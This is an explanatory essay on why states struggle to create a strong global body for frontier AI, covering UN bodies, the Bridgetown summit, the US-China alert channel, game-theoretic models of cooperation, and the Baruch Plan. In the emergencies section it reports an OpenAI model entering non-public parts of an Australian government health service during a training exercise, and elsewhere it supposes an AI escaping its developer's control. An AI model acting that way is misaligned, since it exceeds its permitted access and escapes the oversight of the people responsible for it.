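# Why a global body to govern advanced AI is hard to create, and why it might not deliver its mandate

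## What international bodies for AI exist and what a stronger one would do

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems, but a faulty or misused system may cause harm in any country. Scientists, company executives and UN officials have therefore proposed a global body to govern them. The proposals range from an expert panel to an inspectorate that could order a developer to stop. Several weaker bodies already exist, but states have given none of them the power to inspect AI developers or restrict what they build.

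### The Bridgetown call

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the latest request for something stronger on 23 November 2026, as he closed a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He asked states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The same day, he also made a softer request, asking states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of the UN's own news report, lists six elements he wants in it: common safety measures, similar testing of AI systems, agreed standards and safeguards, minimum rules on transparency, independent experts to evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and help for countries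 that could not otherwise carry out these measures.

The framework would not be binding. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told reporters before the summit that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. Guterres spoke of comparable assessments, a common vocabulary and shared lessons from serious incidents, rather than a single model for all countries, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* records that he had asked for much the same framework at the General Assembly in September. At Bridgetown he added a deadline. He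 leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold states to it.

The summit produced no firm pledges of money, and the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung described the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with a target of about $3 billion in initial contributions, but the declaration names no donors. Participants also suggested that neighbouring countries share pools of GPUs, the chips on which AI models run, so that states without their own computing power could have a basic supply. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that suggestion and a general appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South.

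Neither the United States nor China has publicly committed to the framework. Before the summit, the UN expected the United States to send a senior diplomat and China to send a group of experts. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a promise from either government. It cited an essay in which Gill and the security scholar Renata Dwan point out that both countries stayed out of earlier central initiatives on AI safety.

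Four days before Bridgetown, President Trump said at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and will not allow it, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). At the same meeting, President Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In September 2025, the Trump administration had already rejected calls for a legally binding global oversight body and favored voluntary frameworks and domestic rules (Fast Company, 2025).

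The United States holds 75 percent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China holds 15 percent, according to UN scientific panel figures reported in iTnews' *UN chief warns AI outpacing oversight*. All other countries hold the remaining 10 percent. A framework that every country except these two adopted could help national safety institutions considerably, but it would cover very little of the hardware on which developers train the most advanced models.

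### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The UN has two bodies devoted to AI, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created both in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. An advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023 had recommended them in its 2024 report. According to a United Nations statement by Guterres that year, the report also recommended a standards exchange, a global data framework and a small AI office to support the rest. The advisers did not recommend an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but said states might eventually need one if the risks grew more serious.

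The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. No more than two may come from any one country. Their mandate is to write a yearly report assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report may inform policy but may not prescribe it. The resolution that created the panel gives members no right to demand test results or internal documents from a company.

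In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of forty names for the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence. The panel cannot order anyone to do anything, so the American objection extends beyond binding rules to the UN's right to produce an official assessment of AI at all. Because appointment needs only a majority, the objection did not stop the panel, and American scientists serve on it.

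The panel has worked quickly since. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page of the UN's information centre for western Europe. It then published a short brief on safety and the loss of human control, in time for the General Assembly's debate in September, and another on capacity-building in November, the day before Bridgetown. The November brief notes that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a country that relies on tests in English may not learn where a system fails its own population. A purely American or Chinese assessment might have missed this. A fuller report is due in 2027.

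The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a recurring meeting. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes its mandate as bringing governments and other interested parties together to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons, and hold open and inclusive discussions. At the launch in New York in September 2025, Guterres said the plan had three pillars (policy, science and capacity) and placed the Dialogue under policy (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*). The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and a second will follow in New York in 2027. Opening the Geneva session, Guterres said that the panel would supply the evidence and that the Dialogue "must now give the world direction", according to a United Nations press release.

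The Dialogue seems unlikely to give strong direction. iTnews noted that its organisers did not intend the Geneva session to produce a treaty. Delegates there exchange views but do not hold votes that could commit their governments. The Dialogue's main strength is attendance. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. At the same event, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. A forum open to every state partly answers that complaint. She also wanted things that no forum can supply: payment from an AI company whose system hacks a Barbadian bank, and a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off a model in an emergency.

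### Bodies and channels outside the UN

Premier Li Qiang announced China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and offered the city as its headquarters. Xi Jinping made the case for it again to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. The Chinese government says the organisation would promote cooperation on innovation, help countries of the Global South develop their own AI, and align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. These aims do not include inspecting developers or limiting what they may build. The proposal appeals most to governments that want access to the technology and fear being excluded, and it would give China a leading part in writing the standards. It offers less to states that mainly want a check on the most capable systems, because China is also home to some of the leading developers.

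The United States and China have begun to deal with each other directly on AI. Their officials discussed it during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of that month, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthrough. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, also noted that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

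The White House calls the agreed talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese foreign ministry calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the fullest description in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, and that he expected the two to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list these subjects.

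Much of the US-China alert channel has yet to be worked out. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count as serious, or what the recipient of a warning should do. The article cites the analyst Christopher LaRoche, who worries that without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no date for the exchange planned for that month. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. This came days after Washington had moved to tighten China's access to the technology behind advanced AI and Beijing had threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump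 as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. Still, the channel is the only arrangement specifically about dangerous incidents that both leading powers have agreed to, and a working alert line between them might prevent a disaster that discussions in Geneva would not.

Governments and technology leaders have also backed a growing number of declarations on AI. In February 2026, the same month it voted against the UN panel, the United States joined China and 84 other countries in a statement at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The statement called for secure and trustworthy AI but made no concrete commitment to regulate, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. Norway and Finland have gathered 32 states and the European Commission behind a call for control of frontier models. A French text, the Paris Call for AI Security, had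 the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by the time of Bridgetown. In Washington, several technology executives signed an agreement in September that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times. Such declarations can show where a coalition might form, but they provide no staff or budget and no way to hold signatories to account if they change course.

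### What a stronger body would do

Proposals for a stronger body differ in design, but the same six functions recur. The first is building scientific consensus, so that governments argue from a common set of facts about what AI systems can do and how they fail. The second is setting standards for how to test a model, which results should cause alarm, and what a developer must disclose.

The third function, inspecting, also called verification, means sending staff or using technical instruments to check whether developers and governments keep to what they have accepted. Restricting goes further, by banning or capping certain systems or uses. The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal, had restricting in mind when they cited the Chemical Weapons Convention and bans on human cloning as precedents, as Fast Company reported.

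A stronger body could also respond to emergencies by receiving alerts, warning the governments at risk and helping them contain the damage. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. According to EconoTimes, the company reported no evidence that anyone's individual records were accessed. The incident crossed a national border, but no international body was responsible for receiving a report of it. Alerts alone would not help every country equally, because high-income countries have 500 incident response teams between them and low-income countries have six, according to figures Gill cites from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*.

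The sixth function is sharing benefits, through computing power, training, money or access to models. Unlike the other five, it gives states something they can use at once, and for many governments it is the main reason to join an international body.

| Function | United Nations | World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Yes, through the panel | Not a stated aim | In part: exchange of testing practices expected |
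| Setting standards | Discussion; a framework proposed | A stated aim | No |
| Inspecting | No | No | No |
| Restricting | No | No | No |
| Responding to emergencies | No | No | In part: alerts planned between two governments |
| Sharing benefits | In part: 27 centres of excellence; a fund proposed | A stated aim | No |

Other organisations perform some of the functions in the second row. The International Organization for Standardization and the UN's telecommunication agency publish voluntary technical standards for companies. National AI safety institutes, such as the British one, test advanced models before release, but largely by arrangement with the developers, and they report to their own governments.

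The two empty rows are functions that would require a state to let outsiders inspect its companies or restrict what they do. The rest of a strong regime would depend on them. A limit on dangerous systems means little if nobody can check whether a developer has crossed it. Inspectors in turn need a standard to check against, and a standard needs some agreement on the science. The existing bodies could therefore be early steps toward a stronger regime, as the UN's defenders hope. A sceptic could reply that states have agreed to the steps that required them to give up little, and that the next step would require far more. The record of 2026 does not settle the question, although the American vote against the panel suggests that even the first step was a large concession for one government.

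### The basic concepts

Economists use the term public good for a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not help pay for it. Suppose a group of states pays for tests that show a new model can break into banking systems, and the developer fixes the model before release. Banks in countries that paid nothing get the same protection as the rest. A party that benefits from a public good without contributing to it is called a free rider.

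Free riders create a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed, but each does better by its own standards if it doesn't. A government that slows its own developers for safety alone loses the business, and perhaps military strength, that they would have brought, while the whole world shares the added safety. If its rivals don't slow down too, it may take these losses and gain very little. Guterres had this pressure in mind when he warned in Bridgetown of a race to the bottom on safety standards. The next section describes how economists and political scientists have modeled this problem.

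Some of the listed functions provide public goods, such as a published scientific assessment or a restriction that keeps a dangerous system from spreading. Computing time in a regional GPU pool is not a public good, because one country's use leaves less for the others and the pool's managers can turn non-members away. Benefits that can be withheld in this way are useful as an inducement to join. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, proposed something similar in a video message at Bridgetown, arguing that access to markets should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call. Under such a rule, a company or state that stayed outside would lose market access.

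Some states that stay out of a global body are not free riders, which want the public good but hope others will provide it. Trump told his audience in Shenzhen that AI is almost wholly positive and that regulation would choke it. A government that believes this may see little value in what a strong global body would produce, and a better division of the burden would not persuade it to join. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell this motive from free riding, because a free rider also has reason to say that the good is worthless. The United States' readiness to set up an alert channel with China suggests that it sees some dangers it cannot handle alone.

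An intergovernmental organisation is founded by agreement between states and has states as its members and a permanent staff. The UN is one, and the World AI Cooperation Organization would be another. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue are parts of the UN's work and have no member states of their own. The US–China dialogue is so far a channel between two governments, and either can let it lapse.

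A mandate is the set of tasks that an organisation has formally been given. Capacity is the powers, money, staff, knowledge and access that give it a good chance of succeeding if it tries. An organisation can have one without the other. Guterres claimed in Bridgetown that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI, as the only body in which the whole world has a seat. In the same conversation he said that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for a shift of power from states to a few companies. He was asking for a larger mandate for an organisation that, by his own account, lacks capacity. Some AI companies have the staff and computing power to test the most advanced models, but nobody has given them a mandate to do it for the world.

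A group agent, or collective agent, is a group whose decision procedure lets it form aims and take actions distinct from those of its members. A company with a board is a common example, but a crowd that happens to walk in the same direction is not a group agent. The forty scientists of the UN panel come close to being one for a narrow purpose, since they can adopt a report with which some of them partly disagree. The delegates in Geneva do not, because their talks don't produce decisions of the Dialogue as a body. Philosophers dispute whether the UN as a whole qualifies, as a later section discusses. This matters in practice because a demand that "the UN" should control advanced AI makes sense only if the UN is an agent that can receive the demand.

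### Three separate questions

Debates about a global body for AI often mix three questions that need different evidence. One is whether states can create the body, which depends on what they stand to gain or lose by joining, how much the body can achieve if some of them stay outside, and whether anyone has a duty to build it. The February vote showed that a large majority can set up a UN body over the objection of the most powerful member, provided that the body imposes no obligations on that member. But the same majority could not have set up an inspectorate with access to American data centres, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind states in such matters. The Security Council can bind them, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

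Even once an international AI body exists, its members may be unable to act together. They may well have joined for opposed reasons, some to limit frontier models and others to get cheaper access to them. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where Guterres has long asked for a ban, show how long such a group can go without reaching a decision. Shortly before Bridgetown, negotiators extended the talks until 2028, according to an Associated Press report cited by Berliner Zeitung. An AI body's ability to act therefore depends partly on whether its decision procedure lets it adopt a position that some members dislike and then hold to it.

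A body with the power to make decisions might still be unable to carry them out. Even if states adopted Guterres's framework within the year, including the independent evaluation of advanced models he asks for, somebody would have to hire evaluators who understand the newest systems and could earn AI company salaries instead. Developers would have to give those evaluators access to models before release, and a government would have to be willing to act on a bad result. The fund meant to help poorer countries take part has a target of $3 billion and no named donor, and no one has yet said who would pay the evaluators.

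## Why states fail to create bodies they would all gain from

Two governments may both race to build the most powerful AI systems even if both would prefer that neither did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives several reasons this can happen. A global body that addresses one of these reasons may leave the others in place.

### Two states that can restrain or race

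Suppose that each of two states must either restrain its AI developers until their systems have passed safety tests, or let them race. The table shows how good each outcome is for the state making the choice. The other state faces the same numbers.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Each state gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race, so both would gain from an agreement to restrain. Whether they can achieve that gain depends on what a state gets by racing while the other restrains.

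If racing alone is worth 5, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in either case, so both race and get 2. More trust would not help, because even a state certain that its rival would hold back would race.

If racing alone yields only 3, the game becomes an assurance game, or stag hunt. The best reply to restraint is now restraint, and the only reason to race is fear that the other side will. If the rival restrains itself with probability p, restraint yields 4p on average and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better when p is above 2/3. Two governments that are each 60 percent confident of the other's restraint will therefore both race, and each will see the other's racing as confirmation of its suspicion.

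The two games require different institutions. In the assurance game, verification is enough, because inspectors who can show each government that the other is restraining push p towards 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, both states would still race even with perfect inspections, so a body would have to penalise racing. A penalty above 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other state does. A smaller penalty, such as 1.5, reduces the payoff to 3.5 for racing alone and 0.5 for racing together, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game where restraint is better once p is above 1/2. A weak penalty might therefore work if combined with good verification.

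Which game describes AI depends largely on what governments think a lead is worth. A government that expects the winner to gain lasting military and economic dominance would value a lead at something like 5. If it thinks an untested system could do serious damage at home first, the value is closer to 3. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) argues that states see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and that talk of an arms race has further reduced trust between them. It cites a Chinese delegate who told the UN Security Council that American export controls on chips undermined prospects for cooperation.

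Penalties are hard to arrange because no authority above states can enforce them. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, points out that a country harmed by a broken treaty can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept the punishment. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining.

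States that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a broken agreement by ending their own cooperation. Political scientists call the weight that governments give to these later dealings the shadow of the future. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that breaks an agreement gains 1 at once (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4) if the other side never cooperates again. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile as long as the state values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. States that expect to deal with each other for centuries should easily meet that condition. But a government that believes one successful push to build advanced AI would settle the contest permanently may not expect a later round in which its rival could retaliate.

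### Why wide agreements tend to achieve little

When many states are involved, cooperation may fail even if every state keeps its promises, because too few states make any. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models this problem. The simplest version of the model has N identical states. A state that contributes to a public good bears a cost c, and its contribution gives a benefit b to every state, including itself. No state contributes on its own because c is larger than b, but N times b is larger than c, so all would be better off if all contributed.

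In Barrett's model, each state first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to contribute, and choose what is best for them as a group. Outsiders decide separately and never contribute. Barrett also assumes that members do what they agreed to do.

With k members, each gets kb from the group's contributions and gives up c, so members gain from contributing only if k is larger than c/b. The stable membership is the smallest whole number above c/b. With twenty states, b = 1 and c = 3.5, the stable membership is four, and each member gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the remaining three would each lose by continuing (3 − 3.5 = −0.5), so they stop, and the state that left gets nothing instead of 0.5. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it already gets 4 without contributing and would get only 1.5 as a member.

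The four members gain 2 in total, while the sixteen outsiders, which contribute nothing, gain 64. Their combined gain of 66 is a fifth of what was possible. If all twenty states had contributed, each would have gained 16.5, for a total of 330.

If the cost rises to 18.5, the stable membership jumps to nineteen, leaving only one state outside. But the states have much less to gain, since even full cooperation would bring each of them only 1.5.

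| Cost of contributing | States that join | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all 20 contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 66 | 330 |
| 18.5 | 19 | 28.5 | 30 |

Membership is wide in the second row because each member is indispensable. Members gain so little overall that if one left, the rest would give up, and each of them knows it. When the benefits of contributing far outweigh the burden, the others would carry on without a state that left. They could threaten to stop, but stopping would hurt them too, and once the state had left they would want to renegotiate. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain worldwide cooperation only when the total gains are small.

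This result also suggests that better inspection would not rescue a global agreement, because Barrett's model already assumes that members comply fully. In the first row of the table, the four members keep their commitments, and the other sixteen states have made none for an inspectorate to check.

How many countries join depends on the form of the model. Where costs and benefits follow curves rather than straight lines, a common result is that at most four identical countries will join, however many there are in the world, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). Differences between countries can allow larger agreements. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies this work to debris in orbit, cites studies in which unequal costs and benefits increased both membership and gains.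 But in one analysis described in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, large coalitions formed only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good. Penalties that these models don't include, such as trade restrictions against non-members, can also change the result, as the next section describes.

### When two states hold most of the capability

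For advanced AI, it matters a great deal which states join a treaty, unlike in Barrett's model, where states are interchangeable. Suppose twenty states could provide 20 units of protection in total, divided roughly like the computing power of the world's largest AI supercomputers. The United States would provide 15 units, China 3, and the other eighteen states 2 between them. A treaty joined by all eighteen smaller states would deliver 2 units, while one between only the United States and China would deliver 18. Computing power is a crude measure of who can cause or prevent harm, but better measures would probably not reverse the comparison.

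Free riding by small states is then a fairly minor problem, at least until they or their companies can build comparable systems. Free riding also poorly describes the choice facing the United States and China. Suppose they are in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier and can sign a treaty that both would keep and that takes effect only if both sign. A government that stays out can't benefit from the other's restraint, because the other will race too. Each government gets 4 if both sign and 2 if either stays out, so it should sign. Barrett finds more generally that two states can always sustain full cooperation in his model.

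The greater danger is that one of them refuses to join and no other state can take its place. It might refuse because it expects to win the race, or because it wants better terms. Olson (1965) described such a member's bargaining power in *The Logic of Collective Action*. If a group needs everyone's consent to obtain a shared benefit, any member can threaten to block it unless the others pay a bribe. Other members can do the same, so the group may well end up with nothing.

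Roberts and colleagues suggest that an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States could be enough to reduce the main risks, which makes diplomacy easier in some ways than in fields such as health, where capacity is spread more widely. They also find that the three had chosen different approaches to governing AI at the time of their study. The EU emphasised new regulation, the United States took a more hands-off approach, and China combined industry self-discipline with targeted rules.

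### Who pays to found the institution

Somebody has to impose penalties and hire inspectors. A body that did this for the whole world would itself be a public good, so states can free ride on its creation as well as on the restraint it is meant to secure. Olson argued that large groups don't form organisations to pursue a common interest unless somebody compels the members or offers a separate reward to those who contribute. He wrote that this holds even when all the members agree on the goal and how to reach it.

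Founding an organisation is difficult partly because the work and money it requires must come first and can't be divided into small pieces. The members have to find and talk to each other, bargain over who pays what, and create and staff the organisation before it produces anything. The members of an AI inspectorate would have to agree on which systems it covers, recruit engineers, and build secure facilities for company secrets before the first inspection. The total work and money required also increase with the number of members.

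Groups that have already organised for some other purpose have met many of these costs. The UN General Assembly, for example, had its meeting hall, voting rules and secretariat long before anyone proposed the UN's scientific panel on AI. Those assets would help much less with creating an inspectorate. Chesterman was principal researcher for the advisory body whose proposals on AI states considered at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), he recalls that there was no appetite for anything ambitious and very little money.

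When states do create a joint organisation, they tend to spend too little on it. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) predicted this from the assumption that each nation acts in its own interest. It also predicted that larger members would pay more than their proportional share, and supported both predictions with data from NATO and the UN. If an AI body followed the same pattern, the United States would pay much of the cost, but it voted against the scientific panel, a related body with less power.

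Small groups are more likely to obtain a public good. Olson expected that a group would usually get one if a single member gained enough from it to pay for all of it. The United States could easily afford to pay for an AI inspectorate, but China would be unlikely to accept inspectors hired by the United States alone. The two countries are closer to what Olson called an intermediate group, which is small enough for each member to notice what the others do, but in which no member will provide the good alone. Such a group needs some coordination, and his theory leaves open whether it will succeed.

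### Quarrels over the terms

States must choose among many possible agreements that distribute the gains differently. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues that nearly every attempt at international cooperation therefore involves two problems, first bargaining over which agreement to adopt and then enforcing it.

Suppose the United States and China are considering two treaties. One freezes each side's computing power for AI at its present level, and gives the United States a payoff of 5 a year and China 3. The other sets the same ceiling for both and reverses the payoffs. Without a treaty, both race and get 2 a year. Each government prefers either treaty to none, but China can calculate that it would lose 1 by holding out against the freeze for a year (getting 2 instead of 3), and that if the United States then gives way, China gets an extra 2 in every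 year of the treaty. That gain totals 2 if the treaty lasts one year and 20 if it lasts ten. The United States can make the same calculation about holding out against the equal ceiling.

Fearon thinks that the shadow of the future, meaning how much states value later gains, can both help and hinder an agreement. When states value those gains highly, an agreement is easier to enforce, because each side fears losing years of cooperation. But the terms are also more worth fighting over, which can delay the agreement or prevent it. A strong and durable AI body might therefore be harder to found than a weak one, even if every government expected it to work.

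Trade talks fit this account. In the Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, negotiators made the decisive concessions only just before Congress's grant of negotiating authority to the American president expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. In both cases, Fearon writes, the main obstacle was deciding who would make the concessions rather than how to monitor them. A similar problem arose in the SALT I arms control talks. By the early 1970s each superpower could see by satellite what the other had deployed, but the two sides still had to settle which missiles would count and how many each could keep. Even with better tools for verifying AI agreements, Washington and Beijing could likewise still have to settle the terms.

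Fearon admits that records of negotiations can't prove that bargaining is a larger obstacle than enforcement. Governments may never start serious talks about deals they think they could not enforce, so those deals would leave no record. In the 1950s, for example, when the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, talks about limiting arms were not serious.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner found that states negotiating over global communications, which include broadcasting, radio frequencies and satellites, disagreed about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The frontier is the set of outcomes where no party can gain more without another losing. More information does not settle such a dispute, and in Krasner's cases power largely did. States created joint rules for allocating radio frequencies, because no country could get what it wanted by acting alone. They created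 none for broadcasting across borders or observing the earth from space, where power was uneven and states disagreed on principles. AI at present looks more like broadcasting and earth observation, because power is unevenly distributed and there is a dispute over whether global rules are legitimate at all.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the UN considered creating a body for nuclear technology similar to the one some people now want for AI. In January, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the General Assembly used its first resolution to set up an Atomic Energy Commission, by 47 votes to none. In March an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and hold a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a revised version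 to the commission on 14 June.

Baruch's main addition was to insist that no state have a veto over the punishment of violations. Otherwise, any of the Security Council's five permanent members could have blocked a penalty against itself or an ally. In the two-state game, a penalty on racing would not deter a state that could cancel it. To Moscow, however, losing the veto looked dangerous, because the United States had many friends among UN members and the Soviet Union had few. A friendly majority could approve action against the Soviet Union at Washington's request.

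The two sides also disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working, which would leave the Soviet Union open to inspection and without a bomb while the United States still had its own. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and settle the controls later, which would require the United States to disarm before anyone could check that others were not building weapons. Each government was asking the other to risk the outcome with a payoff of 0.

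At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority made no difference, because an authority that did not cover the Soviet Union could not do its job. In March 1947 the Security Council unanimously asked the commission to keep working. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the plan, and the council passed the reports on to the General Assembly instead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

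*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, some of which draw lessons from this failure. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's loss of support to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. A worldwide cap on AI development would face this objection if it took effect while the United States held most of the computing power.

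It is less clear whether a fairer plan would have succeeded. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have preferred having one to any treaty on offer. Political scientists call it deadlock when the parties have no mutual interest in an agreement. Fearon is wary of using deadlock to explain the decade that followed. He quotes a June 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. Dulles knew that the arms race was costly, but he expected the Soviet Union to give in first. An American official who expects export controls to widen the US lead over China in AI could reason in much the same way.

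### Whether it takes a catastrophe

Chesterman states that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the UN followed the Second. He traces the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. In an earlier essay for Just Security, he proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA but wrote that perhaps the greatest flaw in the analogy was that there had been no comparable shock.

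These examples show that crises often come before new institutions, but they leave out the crises after which states built little or nothing. A catastrophe is evidently not enough to guarantee a new institution. The Baruch Plan failed even though it followed the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The IAEA opened only in 1957, with far weaker powers than the authority Baruch had proposed.

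The two-state game suggests that a disaster helps most if it convinces governments that racing alone is dangerous for the racer, which would lower the payoff from racing alone from 5 towards 3 and make verification sufficient. Hiroshima showed how terrible a nuclear war would be, but it also showed that the bomb worked, which made having one more attractive. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and damaged the developer's own country might push governments towards restraint. A state's successful use of AI in a devastating cyberattack could have the opposite effect.

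A catastrophe is not always necessary, either. Chesterman himself names the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a case of swift action. Nearly every country has joined it. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which caused alarm, but there had been no disaster on the scale of a war.

Barrett's explanation for the Montreal Protocol makes it a less encouraging precedent for governing AI. The benefits of banning ozone-depleting chemicals were so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country acted, so those countries had hardly any collective action problem to solve. The protocol still had to make a ban attractive to poorer states and stop production from moving to countries outside it, which it did partly through trade restrictions.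 Some AI safety work could be similar, since a government may want to know whether a model helps amateurs break into power stations, whatever other governments do. But the same payoffs don't apply to delaying a valuable system while a rival continues.

Smaller shocks may be enough to prompt smaller steps. Chesterman observes that by mid-2026, worries about cybersecurity after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had begun to change the political calculation. He notes that the Trump administration then provided for the government to examine advanced models before release. Although the scheme is voluntary and its tests are classified, it is an example of a government that opposes global regulation responding to a warning before any catastrophe.

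### When states disagree about the danger itself

All of these models except deadlock assume that the parties would be better off if they all showed restraint. If a government doesn't believe that, AI is not a collective action problem for it. Suppose it values mutual racing at 4 and mutual restraint at only 2, because restraint delays medicines and economic growth. It will race whatever its rival does, and neither verification nor trust will change its mind. A penalty might, but the government would then be yielding to pressure and getting nothing it wanted.

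There is good evidence for disagreement on this scale. Chesterman observes that action on climate change is difficult even though scientists largely agree about the problem. On AI, he sees no consensus and even less willingness to act together. Roberts and colleagues report that experts disagree about which problems deserve priority, with some focusing on possible threats to human existence and others objecting to that focus. Apparent agreement can also hide differences. All members of the G20, a group of large economies, support fairness in AI, but at the time of their study the EU was moving to ban certain uses of facial recognition in the name of fairness, while China permitted systems that recognise people's ethnicity and justified them on grounds of social stability.

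The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Chesterman points out that private companies decide much of what matters about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it. A government that wants restraint could still hesitate to impose it on firms its economy depends on. In his essay for Just Security, he wrote that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. On that view, the obstacle is mostly a conflict between winners and losers.

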